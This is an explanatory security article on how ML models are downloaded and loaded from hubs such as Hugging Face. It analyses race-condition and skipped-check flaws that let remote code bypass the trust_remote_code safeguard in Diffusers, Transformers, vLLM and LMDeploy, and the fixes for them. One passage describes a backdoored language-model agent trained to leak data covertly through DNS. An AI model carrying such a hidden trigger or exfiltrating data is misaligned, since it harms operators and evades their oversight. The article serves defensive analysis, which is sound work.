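# Securing how AI models are downloaded and loaded against swapped files and malicious serialized data

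## What happens when a model is downloaded and loaded, and where can an attacker step in?

Developers often use AI models that somebody else has trained. They usually download them from a hub (a website that hosts models) and load them with a library that needs a single line of Python. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, the largest of the five hubs they examined in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Each model sits in a repository, a versioned folder that holds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and a configuration file. This file, usually JSON text, tells the library which classes (templates for parts of a program) to build and how. Some repositories also contain Python code. Loading a downloaded model safely requires that the library load the same files somebody checked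 and interpret them the same way the checker did, and neither is guaranteed.

### One load call from start to finish

Users usually load a model by calling `from_pretrained("author/model")` in one of two Hugging Face libraries: Transformers, mostly for text models, or Diffusers, for models that generate images, video and audio. The string names a repository but not a version. A repository keeps its history as a series of commits, each a fixed state of all the files. Each commit is identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if even one byte of the data changes. The user can add a revision to the call, which can be a branch, a tag or a full commit hash. Branches and tags are labels that the repository's owner can move to another commit, but a full hash always refers to the same commit, and requesting one is called pinning the model. If the user gives no revision,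 the library gets the latest version of the `main` branch, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains, so the user is trusting whoever can change that branch at that moment.

The library turns the name into a commit by sending the hub a short request for each file. In an older release of the download function, shown in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the hub returns the commit behind the name, the file's hash and its size. The function records on disk which commit the branch pointed to and stores the download in that commit's snapshot, the set of files that belong to one commit.

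The library downloads the configuration file first because that file specifies which model to build. It stores the commit the file came from but does not always use it to download the remaining files, according to a reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. For a single-file download, the library uses the stored commit to search the files already on disk. If the file is missing there, the library requests it from the hub under the original revision, e.g., `main`, and the hub looks up the commit for that name again. The function that downloads a whole repository looks up the commit once and uses it for every file. A forum reply is weak evidence, but *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports a similar gap, in which some Transformers routes drop the stored commit before they fetch code. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged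 that gap.

In the source code just mentioned, if the user has pinned a commit and the snapshot on disk contains a file with the right name, the function returns its path without contacting the hub or computing the hash again. If the hub is unreachable, the function uses the last copy it stored for that revision. A repeat load can therefore depend entirely on local files, which any program with write access could have changed.

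The checks come next, although libraries differ on when they run them. By this point, Hugging Face's scanners have already searched the uploaded files for signs of malicious content without loading the model. On the user's side, the main safeguard is the trust check, which exists because a configuration file can only describe parts that the library already contains. A researcher who invents a new way of encoding word order has to ship the Python code for it with the weights, or every user would have to write that code again. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total, and in 4.65% of those on another hub, ModelScope. The practice has grown, and in April 2025 alone, Hugging Face users created 4,898 such repositories.

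Developers call these files remote code. Once the library imports them, they run on the user's machine with all the user's permissions. The library should refuse to load a repository that needs its own code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The option can't grant partial permission, so setting it to true lets the repository run any Python code. The order of operations also matters. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 wrote remote code to disk before checking whether the user had consented.

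Next the library parses the weights. Serialization turns objects in memory into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds them. Some formats hold little more than arrays of numbers, but pickle, Python's built-in format, holds instructions that can call functions as Python reads them. Loading a pickle file can therefore run an attacker's code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, Transformers loads weights from safetensors, a format designed to avoid this, whenever the repository has them, but the repository's owner decides whether to include them.

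The weights are useless without the classes that apply them, and the library picks those classes by reading the configuration file. A JSON file contains no program in the usual sense, but it selects which code runs and with which arguments. The more kinds of model a library can rebuild from such a file, the more code an attacker can choose from. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes weights-only formats, for which the user must get the model's code separately, from self-contained formats, which restore a whole model in one call. It examines two libraries whose security claims for whole models are based on JSON, and reports six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code during loading. In an exchange about one of the flaw reports, Google's security team wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running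 untrusted code—models are code." Weights-only formats avoid much of this risk, but the user still has to trust the source of the code.

Finally the model runs, and an attack can still happen after loading finishes. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) treats loading, inference (the ordinary use of the model) and training as separate phases. A malicious model file may take control of the host system in any of these phases, within the privileges of the user who started it.

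### When the check and the load come apart

Several of these steps rely on a decision that an earlier step made about the same file. This can create a flaw that security researchers know from file systems as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) says the flaw occurs when a program checks an object for some characteristic and then acts as though that characteristic still holds when it does not.

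A standard example comes from Unix. A program running with administrator rights needs to save data for an ordinary user to a file the user has named, such as `/tmp/X`. Because the program can write anywhere, it first checks with the operating system whether the user is allowed to write to `/tmp/X`, and opens the file only if so. Between the check and the opening, an attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and replaces it with a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, although it checked permission only for the original file. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

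Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an attack, both necessary. There must be an interval between two operations, the second of which depends on the first (the programming condition). And the attacker must be able to undo, within that interval, what the first operation established (the environmental condition). An atomic step, one that happens completely or not at all, with no intermediate state that others can see or alter, has no such interval. For the environmental condition they derive a rule. Let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can change what the name o refers to during the interval I. Then for a file f inside the directories d₁ to dₙ,

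w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". A single directory that an untrusted user can redirect makes the whole path untrustworthy. The address of a model is a chain of this sort too: an account, a repository, a branch, perhaps a mirror, and a folder on the user's own disk.

The file-system remedy is to look the name up once and then use the file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file. A path leads to whatever file is there at the moment of use, whereas a descriptor keeps referring to the same file. A branch name behaves like a path, and a commit hash is closer to a descriptor. However, Bishop and Dilger point out that when a program reads a file, an attacker who can alter the contents doesn't need to redirect the name. Unlike a descriptor, a hash protects against altered contents, provided that the program computes it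 over the exact bytes it is about to load.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes systems that verify a large model on the main processor and then run it on a GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. Between these two steps, an attacker may modify the files or the loaded parameters.

Before version 0.38.0, the Diffusers library had a textbook flaw in which files could change between the trust check and the download. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that the library ran the check on a configuration file from one request and fetched the rest of the repository in another, so the branch could be updated between the two.

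A check can also fail without a race. In a skipped check, a file can be loaded without being checked, or the check inspects a different object from the one that is loaded. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has an option called `safe_mode` that is meant to block Python code stored inside a model file. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras ignored this option for files in the older HDF5 format and gave no warning, because the loading function did not pass it to the routine that reads those files. Keras 3.11.3 fixed this by passing the option on and applying the same restrictions to HDF5 files.

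In a reading mismatch, the checker and the loader interpret the same unchanged file differently. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, has the user approve any unfamiliar types that a file names. Digregorio and colleagues report that, for one kind of entry, the check examined a full name assembled from two fields, while the loader used only one of them. A harmless-looking name could therefore pass the check while Skops called a different function. Skops 0.12.0 rejects such an entry unless the ignored field has the value the loader assumes.

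The US National Bureau of Standards described similar flaws in 1976, in a list of seven categories of operating-system security flaw. One category is asynchronous validation, which covers the races. Another is incomplete validation, where a routine checks a value "under some conditions but not under all", which fits Keras well. A third is inconsistent validation, and the example given for it resembles Skops. The routine that created file permissions accepted a blank space inside a name, but the routines that deleted permissions treated the blank as an error, so a user who had shared a file might be unable to revoke the permission.

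A remedy for one of these flaws does not fix the others. Pinning a commit prevents the Diffusers race, because both requests then return the same content, but it doesn't protect against an HDF5 file with code inside or a misleading Skops entry, because either can be part of the pinned commit.

### What the attacker controls

At minimum, an attacker needs an account on the hub. Siddiq and colleagues describe malicious forks, in which the attacker copies a harmless model, adds hostile code, and uploads the result as an improved or compatible version. Digregorio and colleagues add that attackers can also deliver models by email or shared cloud storage. Such attackers control everything in the repository and the timing of every commit, but not the victim's settings, so they must either persuade the victim to set `trust_remote_code` or find a flaw that lets their code run regardless of that setting.

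An attack is easier from an account that users already trust, whether the attacker has stolen a maintainer's password or access token or is a maintainer with bad intentions. Download counts and verified badges make the attacker's files look trustworthy, and users are more willing to allow remote code from a source they know. The attacker's new version reaches everyone who loads the model by branch name, but not users who pinned an earlier commit.

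Other attackers sit between the publisher and the user, where they may tamper with traffic or run a compromised mirror or proxy. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating models as they load, also considers tampering between the publisher and the hub, and a compromise of the hub itself. An attacker who controls the server can replace a file and report a matching hash, so checking the file against that hash doesn't show where it came from.

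Some attackers can write to the victim's disk, for instance to a cache folder on a shared machine. The library may then load the attacker's copy even though the repository on the hub is clean, and later loads may repeat the attack without using the network. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also considers a malicious peripheral device that alters GPU memory directly, after all file checks have finished.

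Researchers assume different attackers, which makes their results hard to compare. Digregorio and colleagues assume that the attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine. *Sentry* assumes that an attacker can tamper with files in the user's storage, but that publishers and the users who verify the files are secure, so it doesn't cover malicious forks. Some of the danger also starts without an attacker. Siddiq and colleagues point to contributors who, without meaning harm, publish insecure code that others can exploit later.

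### Running code and replacing weights

Most of the flaws above lead to arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker's code runs with the permissions of the user who loads the model. The attacker can then read that user's files and credentials, or open a connection to control the machine. This can happen even if the model works perfectly.

An attacker can also change only the model's weights. The file is still valid and the library loads it normally, but the model behaves differently. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes earlier demonstrations, including image classifiers with a hidden trigger and pretrained models that steal the data a later user fine-tunes them on. Its own attack trains a language model agent, a model that can operate software tools, to leak data covertly through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The paper argues that safetensors and scanners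 address only code that runs at load time, and that a conditional behaviour in the weights looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. The point about file formats and scanners is plainly true, since they deal with whether a file can run code and this attack doesn't need the file to run any.

If such a model is a classifier, it can only give wrong answers, but if it is an agent, it can misuse any tools and permissions its operator has granted. A manifest, which lists every file in a model with its hash, can reveal that a third party has swapped the weights, provided the user got the manifest from the publisher by a route the attacker does not control. It cannot detect weights that the publisher trained to misbehave, because the hashes will match.

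## How did a file swapped between two requests get past the trust check?

In Diffusers, an object called a pipeline coordinates the parts of an image generator, such as the tokenizer that splits up the prompt and the decoder that produces the pixels. The configuration file, `model_index.json`, names the pipeline class, which either comes with the library or is remote code from the repository. Before version 0.38.0, an attacker could get remote code past the trust check by changing the repository while a user was downloading it (CVE-2026-45804).

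### Two requests and two commits

When a user calls `DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained`, the library runs `download()`, which in older versions handled both the download and the trust check. According to the OSV advisory, the function first requested `model_index.json` on its own and read its `_class_name` field. This field holds either a plain string naming a class inside the library or, for custom code, a list naming a Python file and then the class to take from it. If the repository contained that Python file and the user had not set `trust_remote_code`, the function stopped with an error.

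If the check passed, `download()` worked out which files the model needed, looked for them on disk, and then requested them from the hub in a second call, which fetched `model_index.json` again. The library had checked only the earlier copy, but it read the configuration from the new snapshot and imported any Python file listed in it without another trust check.

Unless the user had pinned a commit, both calls looked up the latest commit on the branch at the moment they ran. An attacker could therefore leave a harmless commit A in place for the first call and push commit B before the second. The example in the advisory uses `FluxPipeline`, one of the library's own classes:

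| | Commit A, first request | Commit B, second request |
|---|---|---|
| `_class_name` in `model_index.json` | `"FluxPipeline"` | `["pipeline", "FluxPipeline"]` |
| Meaning | Use the library's own class | Take the class from the repository's `pipeline.py` |
| Is `pipeline.py` in the repository? | No | Yes |
| What the library did | Ran the trust check, which passed | Imported `pipeline.py` with no check |

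The swapped file got past the trust check because a decision about commit A was applied to commit B. The check was correct that commit A contained no custom code, and the hub returned the current state of the branch both times. The second call looked up the commit once and took every file from it, which guarded against a mixture of versions within that call but not against a change of commit between the two requests. Comparing hashes would not have exposed the swap either, since the files of commit B match the hashes of commit B.

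Both of Bishop and Dilger's conditions for an attack hold here. The gap between the calls is the interval they require, and anyone who can push to the repository can change what the branch name refers to during that gap. Unlike the attacker in their xterm example, this one doesn't need access to the victim's machine and can be anywhere on the internet. The victim has little reason to suspect anything, because the call succeeds and returns a pipeline that generates images normally.

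The official summary of the flaw could lead defenders to secure the wrong place. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability catalogue that reproduces the CVE record, the library checks the configuration and then loads from "a cached folder that can change". In the attack the advisory describes, however, the change happens on the hub, so locking down the folder on the user's disk would not prevent it.

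### How long the gap lasts and what closes it

The gap is about 0.5 seconds according to the advisory and about 0.3 seconds according to Zaban and Shani. Both figures come from local testing, and neither source describes the connection or gives the number of trials. The figures are probably not independent, because Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran, reported the flaw and the two texts share whole sentences. A slower connection would presumably widen the gap, because the second request would take longer to reach the hub.

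The published demonstration used a debugger to pause the library between the two calls, which left enough time to push commit B by hand. This proves the flaw exists but doesn't show how easily an attacker could hit such a short gap at normal speed.

The advisory lists three situations in which the attack fails. If the user pins a commit hash, both calls fetch the same content. If the user loads the model from a local directory, the library makes no requests to the hub, so an attacker can't swap a file between requests (although the affected versions had other flaws in local loading). And if every expected file is already in the local cache, `download()` returns before the second call, so the attack needs a first download or one that the user has forced.

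A full cache does not protect every user. Zaban and Shani point out that companies run Diffusers in automated build systems and container images. A container that starts with an empty cache makes a first download every time it runs. Returning users may also be exposed, because a user with a snapshot of the old commit probably has to go through the second call again when the branch moves to a new one. This could happen during the attack if the attacker undoes commit B by adding a third commit instead of deleting B.

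### How many users an attacker could catch

The attacker cannot tell when a particular user will load the model, so the attack depends on volume. Suppose that D users download the model for the first time each day, at times spread evenly over the day's 86,400 seconds, and that w seconds pass between each user's two requests. If the branch moves from A to B at some instant, the attacker catches everyone who made the first request during the previous w seconds and has not yet made the second. On average that is D × w / 86,400 people. With n swaps a day, the expected number is

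D × n × w / 86,400.

If a model has 10,000 first downloads a day and an attacker swaps the commit once a minute (n = 1,440), the attacker catches about 83 users a day with a gap of 0.5 seconds, or one in 120, and 50 with a gap of 0.3 seconds. A single swap with the 0.5-second gap would have only about a 6% chance of catching anyone. The model's popularity matters as much as the number of swaps, so the same attack on a model with 100 first downloads a day would catch less than one user a day.

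These figures are illustrative. Zaban and Shani report nearly 200,000 installations of Diffusers a day, but that number can't be used for D, which counts first downloads of one model. The calculation also assumes that every user runs an affected version without pinning, and that the hub lets one account change a repository 2,880 times a day (1,440 swaps and 1,440 reversals). A real attacker would probably swap less often and choose the busiest hours. An attacker who controls a mirror could succeed much more often, because the mirror receives both requests and could answer the first from commit A and the second from commit B every time.

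The attack also leaves evidence. Anyone who starts a load while commit B is live receives its configuration in the first request, so the trust check works and the user gets an error stating that the repository contains custom code in `pipeline.py`. If commit B stays live for b seconds after each swap, D × n × b / 86,400 new users a day get this error. In the example above, leaving B up for 30 seconds of every minute would compromise 83 users a day and show the error to 5,000.

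Restoring commit A sooner reduces the number of errors, but once b is smaller than w, it also reduces the number of users caught in proportion to b, because some make their second request after the branch has returned to A. On these assumptions, there is at least one error for every user the attacker catches. Returning users add to the errors, because `download()` runs the trust check before it looks for a complete cache.

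People might not recognise these errors as an attack. The error message links to the suspicious file on the `main` branch, so a user who follows the link after the attacker has restored commit A won't find the file. A second attempt to load the model then works, which makes the error look like a temporary fault. The message also includes instructions to proceed by setting `trust_remote_code` to true, and anyone who follows them while commit B is live runs the attacker's code. To see the pattern, someone would have to collect several reports or check the repository's history while the swaps were still in it.

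The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, while related Diffusers flaws that need no race score 8.8. The ratings differ only in attack complexity, which is higher for this flaw because the attack depends on timing. GCVE also reproduces a July 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which noted a public proof of concept and rated the technical impact "total" but did not consider the attack automatable. In October, EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, put it at 0.37%. An attack that lasts a few seconds at a time would be hard to notice, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

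### A similar gap in Transformers

Transformers has a related flaw that affects people who have already set `trust_remote_code` to true. Zaban and Shani reported that some loading routes drop the stored commit that the configuration file came from. The function that downloads the repository's Python code then looks up the branch again and takes the newest commit. If the owner has pushed a change in the meantime, the user gets the configuration from one commit and the code from a later one.

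The library prints a warning that it has downloaded a new version of the code. The warning includes advice to "double-check they do not contain any added malicious code" and to pin a revision, but the library runs the code without waiting for a response. The same wording would fit a harmless update, and users who know the repository may not check any further.

Zaban and Shani describe an attack much like the one on Diffusers. The owner of a trusted repository, whose remote code is normally harmless, occasionally adds malicious code, quickly reverts it and removes the malicious commit from the history. An attacker who has taken over the owner's account could do the same. The victims have all agreed to run remote code, so they see no error message that would reveal the attack.

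That agreement also makes the race less important than it is in Diffusers. A user who allows remote code and loads the model by branch name runs whatever code is on the branch, so anyone who starts a load while the malicious commit is live runs it without any race. The flaw only adds users who started just before the commit appeared. The gap between reviewing the code and loading it is more serious. If someone reviews a repository on Monday and loads it by branch name on Friday, the owner has had four days to change it. Passing the stored commit to the code download would prevent the race but wouldn't protect against changes made between review and loading. It would still be worth doing, because an organisation that records the configuration's commit for an audit may otherwise have a record of code that never ran.

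The problem may also be wider than Zaban and Shani describe. They treat the stored commit as fixing the version on most routes. But according to the forum reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, single-file downloads use the branch name again for any file missing from the disk. If that is right, a first load could mix files from different commits even on a route that passes the stored commit along.

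There appears to be no public statement that Hugging Face has fixed this flaw, and Zaban and Shani name no fixed version. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* lists a change called "Forward code_revision to every pipeline loader", which addresses a different problem. The `code_revision` option lets a user pin the Python code separately from the rest of the model, and judging by the change's title, some loaders used to ignore it. The change would help people who pin their code, but it wouldn't make the library reuse a commit it had looked up for itself. Until a fix is confirmed, anyone who needs remote code should pin both the model and the code to full commit hashes.

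### What Diffusers 0.38.0 repaired

Zafran reported the Diffusers race on March 19, 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 0.38.0 on April 30. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) dates the advisory to May 20, but the CVE record did not appear until July 15. A company that relied on the CVE record alone would have learned of the flaw eleven weeks after the fix came out.

Hugging Face could have fixed the flaw by running the trust check where the library imports code, or by making both requests use the same commit. According to the CVE record, the fix was pull request 13448, "Improve trust_remote_code". The pull request moved the trust check out of `download()` and into `get_cached_module_file`, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an advisory for three related flaws that the same change fixed. The advisory describes this function as the chokepoint for every import of custom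 code, whether the code comes from the hub, a community mirror or the user's disk. It doesn't mention any change to how the two requests choose a commit.

The later release history also suggests that version 0.38.0 did not make both requests use one commit. According to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.41.0, released on October 6, included a separate change called "Resolve the revision once at the beginning of from_pretrained", which would have been unnecessary if 0.38.0 had already fixed the problem. It is very likely that the first repair only moved the check, and that for another five months Diffusers could still read its first configuration from commit A and load the model from commit B. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported that 0.38.0 closed the identified variants. That is accurate for unapproved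 code, but the mixing of commits seems to have continued until October.

Moving the check was enough to stop the attack in the advisory. The old check used the first configuration to predict whether the library would later import custom code, and the attacker could make that prediction wrong. The new check runs when the library is about to import a particular file, and it depends on a user permission setting that someone who controls the repository can't change. If commit B arrives in the second request, the library stops with an error at `pipeline.py` because the user hasn't given permission.

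Using one commit for the whole load guarantees that the files belong together, but it doesn't stop code that reaches the library by a route with no trust check. The table compares the two fixes, assuming that the change in 0.41.0 does what its title describes.

| Situation | Check at the point of import (0.38.0) | One commit per load (0.41.0) |
|---|---|---|
| The branch moves during the load and the new commit adds code the user has not allowed | Stops the code | Keeps the load on the old commit |
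| Code arrives by a route that skips `download()` | Stops the code unless the user has allowed it | No protection |
| The branch moves during the load and the new commit changes only the weights | No protection | Keeps the load on the old commit |
| The user has allowed remote code and the owner replaces it during the load | No protection | Keeps the old code, if the code download uses the same commit |
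| The owner replaces the files before the load starts | Stops only code the user has not allowed | No protection |

The third row matters even to people who never allow remote code. Under 0.38.0, an owner could still swap the weights between the two requests, and the trust check would not block the swap because weights are not Python code. When each load uses a single commit, the user gets the older weights. This protection lasts for only one call, so keeping the weights the same across loads requires a pinned commit.

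The check at import also works only if all custom code passes through it. On October 27, 2026, Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.42.1 to fix another way around `trust_remote_code`, in how the library interprets the name of the package that a model's component comes from.

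## How can a model run code past the trust check without any race?

The Diffusers race depends on a commit that changes while a user loads the model. Diffusers and several other libraries also had flaws that let code past the trust check even when the files containing it never changed. Such files can stay in a repository for months and affect everyone who loads it, including users who pinned a commit that contains them. Nearly all of these flaws are skipped checks, and one is a reading mismatch.

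### A missing option that became a file name

The loading function in Diffusers has an option called `custom_pipeline`, which lets a user name a Python file that contains the pipeline class. Most users leave it out, so its value is `None`, which Python uses for "no value". According to GitHub's security advisory *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), two parts of the library treated this value differently before version 0.38.0 (CVE-2026-44827). The trust check took `None` to mean that the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, and allowed the load. A later function added `.py` to the option's value to make a file name, which turned `None` into `None.py`. If the downloaded folder contained a file with that name, the library imported it.

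This is a reading mismatch, because the check and the loader interpreted the same missing value differently. The step that chose which files to download made the same mistake as the loader, so it fetched `None.py` along with the weights. The victim only had to load the model with no extra options. The configuration file could look normal and the pipeline still worked, so the only visible sign was an oddly named Python file.

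GitHub published its database entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-44827, on May 7, 2026, and withdrew it three hours later. Six minutes after that, it published an entry with the same title under a different CVE number. A tool that ignores withdrawn entries might not report CVE-2026-44827, but it should still flag the same versions of Diffusers, because version 0.38.0 fixed both.

### A check on the wrong files

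The other number, CVE-2026-44513, covers three flaws that GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, described in GitHub's second entry, someone loads a model from repository A and names repository B as the `custom_pipeline`, the source of the pipeline code. The trust check looked for the pipeline file only in A's list of files and didn't find it, so the load continued. Diffusers then downloaded the file from B and ran it.

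The remaining two cases concern models already on the user's disk. Diffusers doesn't call `download()` when the user gives it a local folder, and that was the only function that contained the trust check. The library therefore ran an attacker's code whether it came as a pipeline from the hub or as a Python file in the local folder that defined one component of the model.

All three flaws have a severity score of 8.8, but they are not equally worrying. Anyone who names another repository as the source of a pipeline has asked for custom code, though the library should still have required permission. The flaw with code inside a local folder needs much less from the victim, who only has to load a folder that came from someone else. A local copy can contain the same files as a download, though many people probably consider it safer.

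### Are all the Diffusers flaws races?

Four of the five Diffusers flaws would still work if nobody could change the repository or the disk once a load had started. Only the race that Zaban and Shani reported, CVE-2026-45804, would become impossible. They trace every Diffusers flaw they describe to "a classic Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) flaw" and blame the library for splitting one download into two requests. But `None.py` is in the same commit for both requests, and a load from a local folder that contains its own code makes no requests to the hub. Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition, that an attacker can undo what the check established, doesn't hold for any of the four flaws that need no race.

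Later in the same article, Zaban and Shani give a better explanation, which is that the trust check ran entirely in the first phase of loading. Any method that gives the loader unchecked custom code will therefore bypass the check, and a race is one such method. Calling all five flaws TOCTOU because the check happens before the use wouldn't help a defender decide what to fix, since that is true of almost every check in any program. Merging the two requests would have closed one of the five flaws, while Hugging Face closed all of them in 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point of import.

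### A configuration field that fetched code

A single line in a configuration file could make the Transformers library download and run code from another repository (CVE-2026-4372). Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, explains in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* how several harmless-looking features combined to cause it.

When Transformers reads a configuration file, it copies fields it has no special handling for onto an object in memory. It did this even for fields whose names begin with an underscore, which marks them as internal by Python convention. One such field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code that computes attention, the operation that determines how much the parts of a model's input affect each other. Since version 4.50.0, Transformers has been able to download faster versions of such code, called kernels, from the hub. From version 4.56.0,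 setting this field to a value of the form `owner/repository` was enough to make Transformers download a kernel, which is a Python package, and import it.

Transformers discarded the public version of the field when it read a configuration file, but it removed the internal version only when it wrote one. The internal version therefore stayed in place when Transformers read an attacker's file. The trust check was skipped because it guarded the Python files that define a model, and the kernel loader imported Python separately.

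Hugging Face made two changes in version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, ten days after Pluto Security's report. The library now ignores this field and a similar one in configuration files, and it requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organisation. The second change matters more because it applies however the kernel's name reached the loader. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden fields covers only the ones a developer thought of.

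Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions in the 187 days before the fix. However, the attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that time. By the company's own figures, this requirement reduced the risk, since affected versions were downloaded more than 130 times as often as `kernels`. Download counts are a crude measure of users, but the gap is very large. The company argues instead that the requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", and it is probably right that people with the package were attractive targets, because they tend to run models on GPU servers that hold valuable credentials.

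GCVE's official record, *CVE-2026-4372*, lists every version below 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto Security says the vulnerable code first appeared in 4.56.0. The record also includes an assessment from May 26 that found no known exploitation. The CVE was published 81 days after the fix, and the release notes had mentioned only "a security vulnerability" in a list of kernel changes. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly installations were still of affected versions.

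A related flaw in Transformers let an attacker who owned a model's repository turn `trust_remote_code` back on after the user had set it to false. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, the configuration class for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, read the option's value from the repository's own configuration file and passed it on when loading the parts of the model. Checkmarx's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* lists Transformers versions before 5.5.0 as affected.

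### Code on disk before the user consents

Transformers also lets a repository supply its own method of generating text in the file `custom_generate/generate.py`. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* reports that the function for loading this file downloaded it and saved it in the user's Python module cache before running the trust check (CVE-2026-80047). If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed on disk.

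In its first revision, from September 1, 2026, CERT/CC listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and reported no available patch. In the fourth, from September 24, it lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 as affected and 5.17.0 as the fixed version. Someone who read only the first revision could have moved to version 5.9 and believed the problem was solved.

The attacker's code could run later if the library reuses the saved file when the user loads something they do trust. OSV's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, based on the attacker being able to read and change everything the user can. Neither CERT/CC nor OSV describes a demonstration of this later step, so 7.8 seems high for a flaw that on its own only leaves a file behind. Upgrading presumably doesn't delete files saved by an older version, so anyone who has tried unfamiliar models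 should also clear the module cache.

### The same mistakes in inference servers

vLLM is an inference server, a program that keeps a model loaded and answers requests from many users. It needed three separate fixes in about four months for code that ran even though the operator had refused it.

Two of the flaws involved `auto_map`, a field in the configuration file that specifies which class to take from which Python file. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448* describes a configuration class for one family of models that followed this field and ran the code regardless of the user's setting. The field could refer to a second repository, so a user who inspected the first one might have found no code in it. vLLM fixed this in version 0.11.1. In January 2026, GitHub's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026) reported that the server did much the same while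 choosing a model's class. The code ran at startup, before the server received any requests. Version 0.14.0 fixed this second flaw.

Two months later, GitHub's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files* (2026) reported that the files for two other models, Nemotron-VL and Kimi-K2.5, always set `trust_remote_code` to true when they loaded certain components. Both earlier fixes were in place but did not cover the routes these files used. vLLM fixed them in version 0.18.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) lists the same problem under a second CVE number and calls it an incomplete fix of the earlier two. That description is fair, because each patch had fixed only the routes that had been reported.

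LMDeploy, another toolkit for running language models, set the option to true everywhere and gave users no way to change it. In GitHub's *lmdeploy* (2026), the person who reported this later lowered their severity rating to 5.5 out of 10 and called it a matter of safe defaults, since the user chooses which repository to load. That seems reasonable because LMDeploy didn't ignore an explicit refusal, as vLLM did, although anyone used to the default in Transformers would have expected to be asked. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) lists 0.13.0 as the fixed version.

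### Where the check belongs

Many of these flaws arose because the library had a function that could import code from a repository and relied on every programmer who called it to run the trust check first. In vLLM's `auto_map` flaws, the server called a function in Transformers that imports whatever it is given. In CVE-2026-80047, the programmer included the check but put it after the download.

Putting the check inside the function that imports the code would be safer, because no caller could then leave it out. The check must also apply to the exact file that the library is about to import. In the Diffusers flaws, the earlier check either wrongly predicted that there would be no custom code or, for models in a local folder, never ran.

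This rule would not have prevented everything, as the last column of the table shows.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Kind | Would a check inside the import function have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827, Diffusers | The check and the loader interpreted a missing option differently | Reading mismatch | Yes |
| CVE-2026-44513, Diffusers | The check covered another repository's files or never ran | Skipped check | Yes |
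| CVE-2026-4372, Transformers | The kernel loader had no trust check | Skipped check | Only if kernels went through the same function |
| CVE-2026-80047, Transformers | The library saved the code before the check | Skipped check, for the write only | Only if the check ran before the download |
| CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807, vLLM | The server imported code without a check | Skipped check | Yes |
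| CVE-2026-5241, Transformers | The permission came from the repository | Skipped check | No |
| CVE-2026-27893, vLLM, and CVE-2026-46517, LMDeploy | The program always gave permission itself | Skipped check | No |

In the last two rows, a check may well have run, but it used a permission the user had never given. They count as skipped checks because the library never used the user's choice. To prevent them, the library has to pass that choice from the original call to the import without letting the repository or any code in between replace it. The kernel flaw, by contrast, shows that a single import function protects users only as long as every new feature uses it.

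Even a perfectly placed check tests only whether the user has allowed remote code. In the Diffusers case with two repositories, a user who sets `trust_remote_code` to true because they have read the code in A also lets the library run whatever is in B.

### What remote code on the hubs looks like

Few models use the custom code feature that this effort protects. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in about 46,000 repositories on five hubs, or 1.9% of the total. The hubs were Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG, and all 42 repositories in the small OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub collections had custom code.

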